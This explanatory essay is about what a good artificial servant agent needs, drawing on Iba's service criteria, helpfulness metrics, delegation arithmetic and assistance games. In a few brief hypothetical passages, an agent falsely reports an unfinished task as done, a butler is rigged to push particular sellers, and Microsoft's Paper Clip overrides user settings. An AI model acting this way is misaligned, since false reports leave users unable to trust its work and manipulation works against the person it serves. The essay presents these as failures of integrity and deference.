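# What it takes to build an artificial servant that gives good service, and which obstacles look hardest

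## What an artificial servant is and how the question arose

An artificial servant, or servant agent, is software or a robot that carries out tasks for a particular person over months or years, with some freedom in how it does them. The person it works for is its user. The company that makes or runs it is the supplier, and any other person or firm it deals with, such as a railway or a pharmacy, is a third party. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines the closest current equivalent, the "advanced AI assistant", as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. A servant agent is an assistant of this kind that works for one person long enough for habits, preferences and old promises to matter.

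A woman's father leaves hospital on Thursday, and she wants to spend three days with him. She needs a train that arrives before he does, and she has to clear her calendar for the visit. The pharmacy near his house must have his new medicines ready. Somebody also has to heat his room, put clean sheets on the bed and make sure there is no loose rug between the bed and the bathroom.

With tools, she does all of this herself. The railway's website compares fares faster than any clerk could, but she has to direct every step, and it can't help with the pharmacy. A servant agent handles the whole errand. She tells it that her father comes home on Thursday and that she wants to be there, and it works out which trains arrive in time, finds the dentist's appointment on Friday and checks whether the pharmacy delivers. To do this, it needs authority that a timetable doesn't, including access to her calendar,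 her bank card and some facts about her father's health. The agent's scope is what she has authorised it to do, and which accounts, money and data she has authorised it to use.

People value a companion for its company, whatever else it does, and this distinguishes it from a servant. In *Introducing artificial Companions*, Wilks uses the word for software agents that might have identifiable personalities. David Benyon and Oli Mival, who study interaction design in Edinburgh, show how much companions can vary in a chapter of Robert Trappl's collection *Your Virtual Butler* (2013). A cat has no function except to be a cat, they write, while a care assistant hands out medicines and supervises exercise, but people may regard either as a companion.

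One machine can fill both roles, but people judge the roles differently. In the same collection, Zancanaro and colleagues describe two trials of Alice, an animated talking head, with older people in Trento. In the first, focus groups looked at picture stories in which Alice noticed that a woman had fallen and called for help. The groups trusted her less than a real person, and they preferred a professional operator even to a relative. In the second, Alice played the card game Briscola against 42 visitors to a senior citizens' centre over four weeks and teased them about their moves. The researchers regularly offered to switch her off before a game, and nobody accepted. The comparison is loose, since people judged the helper from a comic strip and the card player by playing against her, but Alice was evidently welcome as company without being trusted as much as a person to handle an emergency.

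Reiser and colleagues, who built a robot butler at the Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart, cite a survey of 28 adults about the role they would want a household robot to play. Of these, 79% liked the idea of an assistant, 46% liked the idea of a servant, and few wanted a friend. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people like the idea of a robot doing a servant's job more than they like calling it a "servant".

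### From OLIVER to Siri

The wish for such a servant is very old. Trappl starts from an Egyptian tomb figure of about 4,000 years ago, whose inscription commits it to plough fields, fill channels and carry sand in its dead owner's place. The computing version dates from 1968, when J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who helped create the research network that became the internet, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. They expected each person on the network to have an OLIVER, short for "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder" and named in honour of their colleague Oliver Selfridge. This set of programs and data would look after minor matters for its owner. To do so it would need to know a great deal about the owner, so it would keep a record of what the owner read and bought, whose requests came first and who was allowed to see which files.

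In 1987 Apple made a short film, *Knowledge Navigator*, in which a professor talks to an artificial servant that appears as a man in a bow tie on the screen of a folding tablet. The servant reads out messages and appointments, finds articles for a lecture and places a call to a colleague. The film used actors and a script, not a working system, but it established the image of an artificial servant as a polite figure who understands whatever people say to him.

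The first mass product came out of American military research. Trappl recounts that the defence research agency DARPA funded work on assistants that learn, carried out by SRI International and six universities. This work led to a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Gruber (2009), in *Siri*, a talk to a technical audience the year before the launch, described a "virtual personal assistant" that helps with tasks, converses in natural language, gets to know its user, acts on the user's behalf and improves with time, which is very nearly a servant agent. The version Apple put on its phones in 2011 was impressive for the time but fell far short of Gruber's description. It could book a restaurant table for the speaker and her mother and, when she added that it should "send her an email reminder", identify whom "her" referred to.

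### The Vienna project and Iba's two questions

Few people had asked systematically what it would take to get from these demonstrations to a real servant. The Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Vienna (OFAI) took up the question in 2007 and 2008, with money from the Austrian transport and technology ministry. OFAI's *Prerequisites of the Development of a Personalised Virtual Butler*, the project's summary, states the aim as finding out what psychologists knew about the needs of older people, and which methods of artificial intelligence were available or needed further development. The researchers also asked whether the butler should be a voice, a figure on a screen or a robot with hands, and worried that a machine for everyday chores would neglect what the psychologist Abraham Maslow called growth needs, such as learning and beauty. A two-day workshop brought in participants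 from six countries, and most of the chapters in Trappl's book came out of it.

All the contributors worked from the same story, "Tina and Her Butler". Robert Gassner and Karlheinz Steinmüller wrote it for a vision of the future that the German research ministry had commissioned. The story is set in 2020, when Tina is nearly 70. Her butler, James, is software that speaks through her home and her bracelet. He announces calls, keeps her calendar, compares prices and negotiates offers. When she struggles to remember the name of her granddaughter's friend, he supplies it. When her own friend misses a bus, he finds out when the friend will arrive. He also reminds Tina that she promised to water a neighbour's flowers, which she would rather have forgotten.

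The story also shows the drawbacks of artificial servants. Tina has spent over five years breaking James in. Her insurance against his mistakes lapses unless certified technicians inspect him every six months, and she wants them to check, among other things, for illegal software that would make him push particular sellers' goods. After each service, she worries for days that he may have changed. The neighbour's butler insists on having spilt water cleaned up at once, while Tina is still standing in it, because its absent owner likes it that way.

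Wayne Iba, a computer scientist at Westmont College in California, had been thinking about such machines for a decade. In *Artificial Service vs. Artificial Servants* (Iba, 2003), he complained that many programs meant to help people do not, and that their builders lack a clear idea of what service is. *Before We Get There, Where Are We Going?* (Iba, 2013), his chapter in the Vienna book, builds on that complaint by asking what makes service good, meaning that it really helps the person served, and what a builder would need to make agents that give such service.

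The order of the questions matters because builders of a servant may not know when they have succeeded. Iba contrasts this with most expeditions, where the destination is obvious and the difficulty lies in the route. He answered the first question with a set of criteria, of which competence is only one, and tried some of them out on simple agents in a simulated world. He answered the second with a list of technical and social prerequisites. He judged that many of these were already available or within reasonable reach of the methods of the day, but he expected some of the remaining technical and social challenges to be very difficult to overcome. He singled out one obstacle that builders tend to overlook, which is that help is "a two-way street" and getting the user to do his or her part might prove as hard as anything on the machine's side.

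### What the 2013 authors had and what they lacked

Several contributors to the Vienna book judged the parts of the problem they knew, and their judgements fit together well enough, though nobody in the book gave an overall assessment. Besides Iba, these contributors include Stefan Rank of OFAI, who read the Tina story as if it were a technical specification and extracted seven unsolved problems from it. Roger Moore, a speech scientist at Sheffield, covered spoken language, and Reiser and colleagues covered robots.

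| Standing in 2013 | What a butler like James requires | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Control of locks, coffee machines and watering systems; searches and purchases over the network | Iba |
| Available | Dictation and simple spoken commands | Moore |
| Within reach | Doing what the user was about to do anyway, from a record of habits | Iba |
| Within reach | Rules on liability, modelled on those for cleaning firms | Iba |
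| Within reach | Robots that fetch and carry in known settings, with a remote operator to help out | Reiser and colleagues |
| Missing | Conversation on any subject | Iba, Rank, Moore |
| Missing | Common sense and specialist knowledge in a form that a machine can use on the spot | Rank |
| Missing | One picture of the user's preferences across all areas of life, and the tact to apply it | Rank |
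| Missing | Instant reactions, in several places at once | Rank |
| Missing | Coordination of many tasks that compete with one another | Rank |
| Missing | Robots that cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects | Reiser and colleagues |
| Missing | An accepted bargain over privacy, and users willing to be reminded and corrected | Iba |

Some of these entries rest on measurements. Moore reported that the best speech recognisers still got 20 to 50% of words wrong in spontaneous speech. He suspected that more data would not fix this, because accuracy seemed to be levelling off well short of human performance. Reiser and colleagues tested their robot, Care-O-bot 3, in a Stuttgart care home for a week in May 2010. It drew water from a cooler, drove down a busy corridor and handed drinks to residents more than 20 times. However, the team had left out the step of finding and grasping a cup, and many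 residents put the water down without drinking it. They also acknowledged that a robot that performs well in one setting can fail completely when someone moves the furniture.

Other entries are informed opinions. Rank thought that the step from conversation on fixed topics to open conversation was unsolved, and that 2020 was a rather optimistic date for it. But he regarded coordination as the central problem for any autonomous agent. James has to handle payments, appointments and household machines while monitoring Tina's pulse, and these tasks will often conflict. Rank compared the work to managing a small company.

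Open conversation, which Iba too had called both the most critical ability and the most remote, was the first of the missing abilities to be achieved, and Rank's predicted date was not far off. This advance also displaced the old method of building assistants. Gabriel and colleagues note that Siri and Amazon's Alexa relied on narrow AI for jobs such as intent classification, which sorts what the user says into one of the kinds of request that programmers have provided for. These assistants could not handle a request that nobody had foreseen.

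### How a present-day agent works

A present-day artificial servant is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as a request for action, known as a tool call. A tool call can make other software search a timetable, send a message or click a button on a web page.

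The model and the surrounding program work in a loop. For the hospital visit, the program first assembles the text the model will read: the supplier's standing instructions, the daughter's request, any notes from earlier dealings with her, and a description of each available tool. The model continues this text with a tool call, such as a search for trains that arrive before noon on Thursday. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. If the only suitable train has sold out, the model may search for trains on Wednesday evening or write a question to the daughter. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message, the program reaches a limit on time or cost, or a built-in check pauses it until the user approves a payment.

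No programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance, so one agent can handle errands that nobody at the supplier thought of, and two attempts at the same errand can take different routes. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next except what is in the text. If the daughter mentioned in March that she cannot travel backwards on trains, the program must have stored the remark and must add it to the model's text again in October. Everything reaches the model in the same stream of text, whether the user typed it or a stranger wrote it on a web page.

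Products built on this loop are on general sale in late 2026. Gabriel and colleagues date the earliest of the new assistants, among them Google's Gemini models and Microsoft's Copilot, to the second half of 2023. At first they mostly answered questions, summarised and drafted text. In 2025 suppliers began to sell assistants that could run errands. OpenAI's Operator, released that January, worked a web browser on the user's behalf and stopped for the user to enter passwords and card details. Its successor that July, ChatGPT agent, could also consult the user's mail and calendar. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models and advertised that it would book tables, order groceries and arrange repairs. For the hospital visit, such products can handle the train, the calendar and, where the pharmacy takes orders online, the medicines, but not physical chores such as making the bed. The robot company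 1X opened orders for a household machine called NEO in October 2025, and planned from the outset to have its own staff steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

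## Telling good service from finished tasks

Suppose the agent buys the daughter a non-refundable ticket for Thursday morning, and the doctors then keep her father in hospital until Friday. The agent has finished its task, but the daughter is worse off than she would have been without its help, because she has a ticket she can't use and a dispute with the railway ahead of her.

In the 1990s, Iba helped build software that learned to predict what its users would want next. Iba and Burwell (2005), in *Building a Testbed for Studying Service*, concede that although the predictions were good, it was never clear that the users were better off. The builders had chosen which features to develop as opportunities arose, without asking what would help most.

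Iba's *Before We Get There, Where Are We Going?* describes several ways competent work can fail to help. If two steps have to happen in a certain order, a helper that starts with the wrong one may achieve nothing. A helper may do the easy part of a job and leave the user with the part she was stuck on. It may also take over something she enjoys. If the daughter likes planning what to cook for her father, an agent that orders the groceries before she has planned the meal takes away a small pleasure.

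An agent can also give good service without finishing a task. Iba imagines a user who can do task B but doesn't know how to begin task A, and a helper who can do all of B but only part of A. The helper does more good by starting A. An agent that can't apply for a care allowance on the father's behalf, but finds the right form and lists the documents it requires, may help the daughter more than one that books a train she could have booked herself. This only works if she knows where the agent stopped. If it fills in half the form and reports the application as sent, she is worse off than if it had done nothing.

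### Six criteria

In 2003 Iba wanted service to be relevant and reliable, and to promote trust in its results. He later expanded this into six criteria: competency, attention, anticipation, persistence, deference and integrity. He presented them in a lecture at Westmont College, which the Santa Barbara Independent covered. His chapter in Trappl's collection explains each of them, mostly with examples from restaurants and the Tina story.

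**Competence** is the ability to do the task. The agent finds a train that arrives in time and buys the right ticket for it.

**Attention** means keeping track of the user's situation as it changes. A good waiter refills the water glasses and checks them more often when the diners start drinking more. An attentive agent notices the hospital's message about Friday before it buys a ticket for Thursday.

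**Anticipation** means meeting a need in good time, perhaps without being asked. James does this when he finds out how late Tina's friend will be. The daughter's agent might check whether the pharmacy will still be open when her train gets in.

**Persistence** means seeing a task through. If the pharmacy doesn't reply on Tuesday, the agent tries again on Wednesday. Iba's example is James's reminder about the neighbour's flowers, which may follow several earlier ones. Iba admits that a persistent servant risks becoming a pest.

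**Deference** means putting the user's goals ahead of the helper's own. A sophisticated software agent may set goals of its own, such as background research for future errands, but these should normally wait when the user asks for something. Iba also considers the neighbour's butler deferential because it mops up at once, as its owner prefers, though the same act is poor service to Tina.

**Integrity** means the helper doesn't misrepresent information or services and charges fairly. If an agent never reached the pharmacy, it reports the failure and doesn't tell the daughter that the medicines are waiting.

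Iba's example of bad service in the lecture was the Paper Clip, the cartoon helper that Microsoft once included in its word processor. According to the Santa Barbara Independent, the Paper Clip was known for making unwanted corrections and turning functions back on after users had disabled them. By the six criteria, it showed plenty of anticipation but very little attention or deference.

The chapter in Trappl's collection suggests further criteria, including discretion and empathy. Discretion matters because even a search query can reveal what the user wants and how much she would pay for it. Empathy is the ability to reason from someone else's beliefs and values. Timeliness is an awkward candidate because help can come too early as well as too late, whereas Iba thinks more of any of the original six criteria makes help better, other things being equal.

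That seems right for competence and integrity, but his own remark about pestering counts against it for persistence. Chris Hoeckley, a philosopher who spoke at the same event, pointed out that anticipation is also sometimes unwelcome. A buyer therefore shouldn't score an agent on each criterion and add up the results. Integrity should also be judged separately, because much of what a user knows about an agent's work comes from the agent's own reports. If those are false, her scores on the other criteria mean little.

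### Three modes of service

The six criteria concern the quality of help. Iba's *Before We Get There, Where Are We Going?* separately describes three modes in which a servant can give it.

In responsive service, the servant answers an explicit request. Iba considers this the simplest mode, however hard the task is. He puts "bring me that pitcher" on the same level as planning a dinner party for ten close friends, arguing that in both cases the servant just does what the user specified. But the user specifies very little in the second request. The servant has to know who the friends are, what they eat and how much the host wants to spend, so even a plain request may require a lot of attention.

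Iba divides anticipatory service, which the servant provides without being asked, into mimicry and invention. In mimicry, the servant learns the user's habits and does what she was about to do anyway. In invention, it works out what it would do in her place, which may be something better that she would never have thought of. Invention has more to offer, but users may refuse it. When Iba worked on air-traffic control software at NASA's Ames Research Center, everyone in the laboratory accepted that controllers would reject any solution they would not have chosen themselves, even one that was provably safer and more efficient. Hoeckley objected instead that people who rely on inventive assistants "cede control to the machine's designer".

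Instructive service changes what the user does, so that she won't need the same help again. An agent could show the daughter how to set up a repeat prescription instead of ordering the medicines every month. Iba considers this the most demanding mode because the user has to learn something. Watching the agent may not be enough, since she may miss the connection between an action and the goal it serves.

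Ellerman (2007) argues that most outside help in development aid is unhelpful because it overrides or undercuts people's growing capacity to help themselves. This argument applies less widely to errands than to aid, since few people want to get better at comparing train fares. It applies more strongly to things the father needs to keep doing to stay independent, such as managing his own medicines.

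### Experiments in a grid world

Iba tested parts of this account on software agents, with other software agents playing the users. Iba and Burwell say they left people out because experiments with people run at human speed, and researchers can't give someone the same problem again under different conditions without the first attempt affecting the second. They also can't control how someone reacts to an offer of help.

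Their simulator, MÆDEN ("multi-agent EDEN"), extends a 1992 program called EDEN. An agent in a grid of squares has to find and eat food before its energy runs out. It can smell the direction of the food from any distance, but can see only a patch of seven squares by five. Walls block its path, keys open doors and hammers break rocks. The agent can squeeze through a narrow gap only if it is carrying nothing. In one sample problem, a rock blocks the way to the food, and the hammer lies in a room with a door and a narrow gap. The agent can enter through the gap but can't carry the hammer back out that way, so it must first find the key to the door.

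In the first experiments, the simulated user could only move towards the food and ask for help. The helper had all the skills the researchers had programmed, including following walls, opening doors and building maps. When the user asked for help, it paid the helper in the simulator's currency. The helper then searched for the food and, if it succeeded, came back and guided the user there.

Iba and Burwell measured how many problems the user solved, how much time and energy it used, and how much currency it spent on help. They sometimes combined time, energy and currency into a single measure of resources consumed, and treated help as more valuable when this total was lower. They describe the results without giving numbers.

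Two of the results mainly confirmed that the simulator worked. With a skilled helper, the user solved problems that it could not have solved alone. Help was also worth more when the helper devoted more of its resources to helping. Iba later used this setting to represent integrity, as the share of the payment that the helper spends on helping.

Users that asked for help freely reached the food more often than those that asked rarely, but they sometimes paid for help they didn't need. Those that asked rarely sometimes saved their money and reached the food by luck, but more often they missed help they needed. A person deciding how much to delegate faces the same choice, though the best answer depends on the price and quality of the help.

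Iba and Burwell had also predicted that help would be worth more on harder problems, but the results did not support this, and on the hardest problems the value of help tended to fall. They attribute this to their measure of value, which counted the resources consumed but not whether the user reached the food. Hard problems presumably took longer and used more resources, even with help, but with help the user survived problems it could not have survived alone. Anyone who judges an agent only by the time and money it saves can likewise undervalue it on the errands where the user needs it most.

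Later experiments used a more flexible design called GARCIA, in which researchers could give each agent any combination of about two dozen skills. The chapter in Trappl's collection describes how they turned the criteria into settings. Attention, for instance, was how long a helper waited before checking whether the user still needed what the helper was looking for. Persistence combined how readily the helper gave up with how long the user would wait. The published tests varied competence, persistence and integrity, with the expected results. Pairs of agents did best when they had the full set of skills between them.

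The effect of the user's commitment surprised Iba. Users that stayed with their helper solved more problems, and did so more efficiently, than those that asked for help, lost patience and went back to solving the problem alone. Iba compares the impatient users to students who can't be taught. However, he had mostly paired weak users with more skilled helpers, where patience is very likely to help. A user that waits for a bad helper loses time and energy, so the result is weak evidence for trusting every agent.

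The simulated users also lacked most of what makes people hard to serve. Their only goal was to eat the food, so a helper never had to guess what they wanted or choose between their wishes. They used a small fixed vocabulary of objects and states, which left little room for misunderstanding. They couldn't enjoy a task, resent a reminder or mind that a stranger knew about their health. The helpers always tried to help when asked, so their deference never varied, and they couldn't anticipate needs. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about when the benefits of help outweigh its drawbacks, but almost none about tact.

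### Helpfulness as a difference in cost

A simpler measure compares what a job costs with and without the helper. Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define helpfulness, H, as follows:

H = cost to the person alone − cost to the person and the robot together

In one example, a person takes nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone, but only six with a robot that can, for instance, heat the oven while she fetches the butter. The robot's helpfulness is 9 − 6 = 3 steps, and its relative helpfulness is 3/9, or 33.3%.

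A robot that boils water for spaghetti while she makes her pie scores zero. One that keeps dropping the flour scores below zero, because the pair need more steps than she would need alone. If she always burns her pies and the robot never does, the number of steps she would need alone counts as infinite, and so does the robot's helpfulness. This avoids the mistake in Iba and Burwell's measure, but it doesn't help a buyer much, since infinite helpfulness would justify any price. For a job she can't do herself, she has to put a finite value on having it done, such as what she would pay a person to do it.

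Freedman and colleagues couldn't test the measure on people because of the pandemic, so they simulated a kitchen in which agents stack ingredients. The simulated person took 10 steps to make the pie alone and 6 with the robot, a relative helpfulness of 40%. In a cluttered version of the kitchen, the pie took 16 steps alone and 8 with the robot, or 50%, because there was more rummaging for the robot to take over. In one run in the tidy kitchen, the robot watched for two steps before it could tell which dish the person was making. The pair still finished in six steps, so at least in this case, watching first didn't slow them down.

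The measure depends on what counts as a cost, which can be steps, seconds or miles driven, and can also reflect preferences. Freedman and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who likes motorways so much that driving on one costs her less than doing nothing. Likewise, if the daughter's pleasure in planning meals makes it cost her less than sitting idle, an agent that plans them for her saves her nothing. But if only the user's effort counts, the most helpful robot is one that does all the work, which Freedman and colleagues fear would encourage people to be lazy. The measure also covers one task at a time, so it doesn't count the effort that a servant's teaching saves the user next month.

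The same researchers simulated a robot that had to guess whether a person wanted oatmeal, cereal or waffles for breakfast. Over 2,100 runs, a robot that acted on early guesses was more helpful on average than a cautious one, though it also failed more often. But each run ended when the robot failed, so the results leave out the work of throwing away the wrong breakfast and starting again, which may be the largest burden for a user.

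### When delegating pays

*Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) treats helping as a gamble, because it takes resources and the helper may not know in advance how effective it will be. A user who delegates a task is also gambling, and her odds are easy to calculate.

Take an errand that would cost the daughter 30 minutes. It takes her 4 minutes to explain it to the agent and 5 to check the result, so she spends 9 minutes whatever happens. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she loses a further R minutes, which include doing the errand again. On average, delegating costs her 9 + (1 − p)R minutes, and it pays when this is less than 30:

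(1 − p)R < 21, or p > 1 − 21/R

If the agent books the wrong train, she might need an hour to claim a refund and book another. With R at 60, p must exceed 0.65, so an agent that fails three times in ten is still worth using. If the agent fails to arrange the medicines and she finds out only when she reaches her father's door, she might spend ten hours on phone calls and a trip to a hospital pharmacy. With R at 600, p must exceed 0.965.

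The same agent can therefore save her time on one errand and waste it on another. If it succeeds nine times in ten at both, the train errand takes 15 minutes of her time on average, half what it would take without the agent. The medicines take 69 minutes on average, 39 more than if she had arranged them herself. She can't tell from a benchmark score which of her errands the agent would make quicker, because the score averages over other people's tasks.

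She can do more to reduce R, the time she loses to a failure, than to raise p, the agent's chance of success. Suppose she spends another 5 minutes calling the pharmacy on Wednesday, while there is still time to fix any problem, and this cuts the time lost to a failure from 600 minutes to 60. She now spends 14 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds, but the agent needs to succeed only 73% of the time for her to break even. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the errand takes her 20 minutes on average, so delegating it now saves her time.

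Shorter explanations make less difference. If the agent remembers enough about her father that she can explain the errand in 1 minute instead of 4, the required success rate falls from 0.65 to 0.60 for the train, but only from 0.965 to 0.96 for the medicines. Memory makes an agent more pleasant to use, but it does little to justify trusting the agent with errands where a mistake would be serious, unless it also prevents some mistakes.

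### An acceptance test

A buyer can learn most of this from a trial of about a month. She lists the errands that come up and sorts them by how much harm a failure would do. For each low-stakes errand, she tosses a coin to decide whether she or the agent will do it. Without the coin, she would tend to give the agent the easy errands, and it would look better than it is. She records the minutes she spends, including time spent explaining errands, answering the agent's questions, and checking and fixing its work. She keeps the record open until the tickets and deliveries have been used, because some failures only show up then.

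Seven straight successes on errands like the train are good evidence that an agent succeeds more than 65% of the time, because an agent with only that success rate would complete seven in a row less than once in twenty attempts. For errands like the medicines, the same standard of evidence takes 85 straight successes, which no household will collect in a month. She should therefore keep such errands out of the coin toss and delegate them only if she can make failure less serious, as with the call on Wednesday.

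Minutes don't measure everything on Iba's list, so she should also stage a few situations. She can use refundable bookings and ask a friend to play the pharmacy.

| Criterion | What the buyer does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Gives the agent ordinary errands, as above | She spends fewer minutes than on the errands she does herself, repairs included |
| Attention | Moves her father's return from Thursday to Friday in her calendar after asking for a train | The agent notices before it buys the ticket |
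| Anticipation | Asks for a train that arrives after the pharmacy closes | The agent points out the problem and leaves the decision to her |
| Persistence | Has the friend ignore the first two messages | The agent tries a third time at a reasonable interval, without bothering her in between |
| Deference | Tells the agent that she will plan the meals herself, then a week later asks it to prepare for the visit | The agent leaves the meals alone |
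| Integrity | Asks for something impossible, such as a seat on a train that doesn't run | The agent reports that it failed, and what it did and didn't do |

The impossible errand also shows whether the agent is useful when it can't finish a job. If it finds a bus that covers the missing stretch, it has helped her the way Iba's apprentice helps.

She should then decide which errands to give the agent, and might let it book trains but not handle prescriptions. A false report should end the trial, however much time the agent has saved, because it casts doubt on every success she hasn't checked herself. If the agent passes, she should repeat the staged situations whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. Tina would have learned more from half an hour with this table than she did from listening for changes in James's voice in the days after each service.

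## Learning what the user wants and remembering it

An agent has to understand incomplete requests. Suppose a woman writes to her agent, "Get me a train on Thursday." She doesn't mention that she has to arrive before her father does, because that is obvious to her. Her past trips won't reveal it, so the agent has to find it in her calendar or ask her.

She also has stable preferences, which she doesn't want to repeat for every trip. She can't ride facing backwards, and she would rather pay more than change trains. Her past trips do help the agent learn these preferences, and the more trips it has on record, the better.

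A user's preferences can change. For years she took the cheapest train, but now that her father is ill she takes the fastest. Forty records of cheap tickets will make an agent more confident that she wants the cheapest, so the evidence that helps it learn her preferences can also stop it from noticing that they have changed. Suppliers tend to sell solutions for learning preferences, remembering them and noticing changes as "personalisation", which hides this conflict.

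### From calendar rules to stored notes

In the early 1990s, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned how its user scheduled meetings. It looked in recent calendar entries for rules, such as how long meetings with students usually lasted and where they took place, and offered its predictions as defaults that the user could accept or overwrite. Its predictions got worse when a new semester changed the user's timetable, then improved as new entries replaced old ones.

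CALO (short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"), the DARPA project that led to Siri, began in 2003. Its calendar software offered the user several ways to schedule a meeting and learned from her choice. Such a program describes each option by features, such as the hour and any clash with other meetings, and gives each feature a weight. When the user picks an option, the program adjusts the weights so that this option scores higher than the ones she rejected. After enough choices, it can rank schedules she has never seen. However, it can only learn about features its builders included, so if they left out travel time to her father's house, it would never learn that this matters to her.

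Language models removed the need for such a list, because they can work with preferences stated in ordinary words. Present-day agents combine four methods.

The simplest way to learn what the user wants is to ask a clarifying question. The agent lists the plausible readings of a request, works out what it would do under each, and asks only if the answer would change what it does. For example, "Do you need to arrive before your father?" is a good question if the answer decides which ticket to buy.

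Stored notes carry information from one conversation to the next. After a conversation, a language model extracts facts worth keeping, such as "can't travel backwards on trains". Another program converts each note into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for notes about similar things. When a new request arrives, the program converts it the same way, retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest and adds them to the text the model reads.

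With a long context, the agent skips the selection and gives the model the whole history. This avoids losing facts during extraction, but each request costs more, and the model still has to work out which of two conflicting remarks is current.

Training on human ratings changes the model itself, usually for all users at once. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt. From many such comparisons the supplier fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, typically by assuming that

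P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. The supplier then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses the same kind of evidence as CALO's calendar, but the model learns what raters in general like and little about this particular user. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, also argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single answers that look good immediately.

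### The assistance game

An assistance game treats the user's goal as something the agent has to discover. It has two players, the user H and the agent R, who act in the same world and earn the same reward. The user knows what the reward depends on, while the agent starts with only a probability for each possibility. In the notation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the game consists of:

- a set of states s, and a set of actions for each player, a_H and a_R;
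- a set of possible goals θ, with a probability for each at the start;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive at every step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The user chooses her actions knowing s and θ. The agent chooses its actions from the history of states and actions so far, without seeing θ. Together they try to maximise

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

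where E is the average over possible goals and over chance events, and the sum runs over all steps t. Everything the user does is evidence about θ, so the agent can learn from a purchase or a correction as well as from an explicit instruction.

Suppose the request for a train on Thursday has only two possible goals. Based on past trips, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the cheap afternoon train and 0.3 to the early one. The right ticket saves the daughter 20 minutes, the wrong one again loses her 60 minutes, and answering a question takes her 2 minutes.

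| What the agent does | Minutes saved on average |
|---|---|
| Buys the afternoon ticket | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4 |
| Buys the early ticket | 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 60 = −36 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks, then buys the right ticket | 20 − 2 = 18 |

Because the agent is uncertain which train she needs, asking is far better than buying the afternoon ticket now. If it treated its best guess as certain, it would expect buying the ticket to save her 20 minutes and a question to waste 2. It should buy without asking only if its confidence in one train exceeds 97.5%, the point at which the expected saving reaches 18 minutes. Waiting can be even better than asking. If the hospital will put the discharge time in her calendar this evening, the agent will learn the answer without bothering her, and it should wait as long as the delay would be less trouble for her than the question. The decision is harder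 in practice because interruptions vary greatly in how disruptive they are.

People helping strangers behave in much the same way. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs play a game with coloured blocks. One player had a secret goal, drawn from a set of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to one room. The helper could move a block or pass. Helpers passed on more than 40% of their first moves, but less often later, once they had seen more of their partners' moves. The partners also made their goals easier to infer by choosing first moves that ruled out more of the other goals than chance would predict.

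Kumar and Steyvers tried to reproduce this with simple models. One model helper calculated the probability of each goal and chose the move with the best expected gain, counting a pass as worth nothing. In an example with hand-chosen settings, it passed with a probability of 0.1%. Adding a rule that made it hesitate when the two most likely goals were close in probability raised this to 97.6%. An agent therefore needs to account for what it would learn by waiting, as well as being uncertain. The assistance game does this automatically because it adds up rewards over all future steps.

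### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger world, in which an agent helps a person build a house in Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air, and there are about 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct action and lose a point for each incorrect one.

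Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It failed because most of the agent's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so the agent learned to build almost nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then simulates sequences of actions by both players and picks the most promising one. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero could search ahead more easily because it was given the rules and the goal.

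The network needed far more practice games than people could play, so it trained with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight ways of simulating them. Simulated people that tried to score as many points as possible built much faster than real ones and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from simulated people that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

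With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved four actions. The researchers then had 16 people each build a house alone, with each assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

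The study shows that an agent can infer a complicated goal from what someone does, without any conversation. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the rival assistant received only the equivalent of a chatbot's first stage of training, which comes before any ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues left ratings out because a single step in Minecraft is hard to judge by itself.

Several things stop the method from scaling to daily life. The agent learned from a reward that a computer could calculate exactly by comparing the house with a blueprint. There is no such exact measure of a good visit, and the daughter may not know what she wants until she sees the options. The method also needs a simulated person who behaves like the real one, which is much easier to build from 18 recordings of people stacking blocks than from several years of a family's life. The goal in the game stays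 fixed until the house is finished, so the method as tested doesn't address changing preferences. Finally, the agent can remove a misplaced block in one action, but some mistakes in daily life, such as sending a message to the wrong relative, can't be undone.

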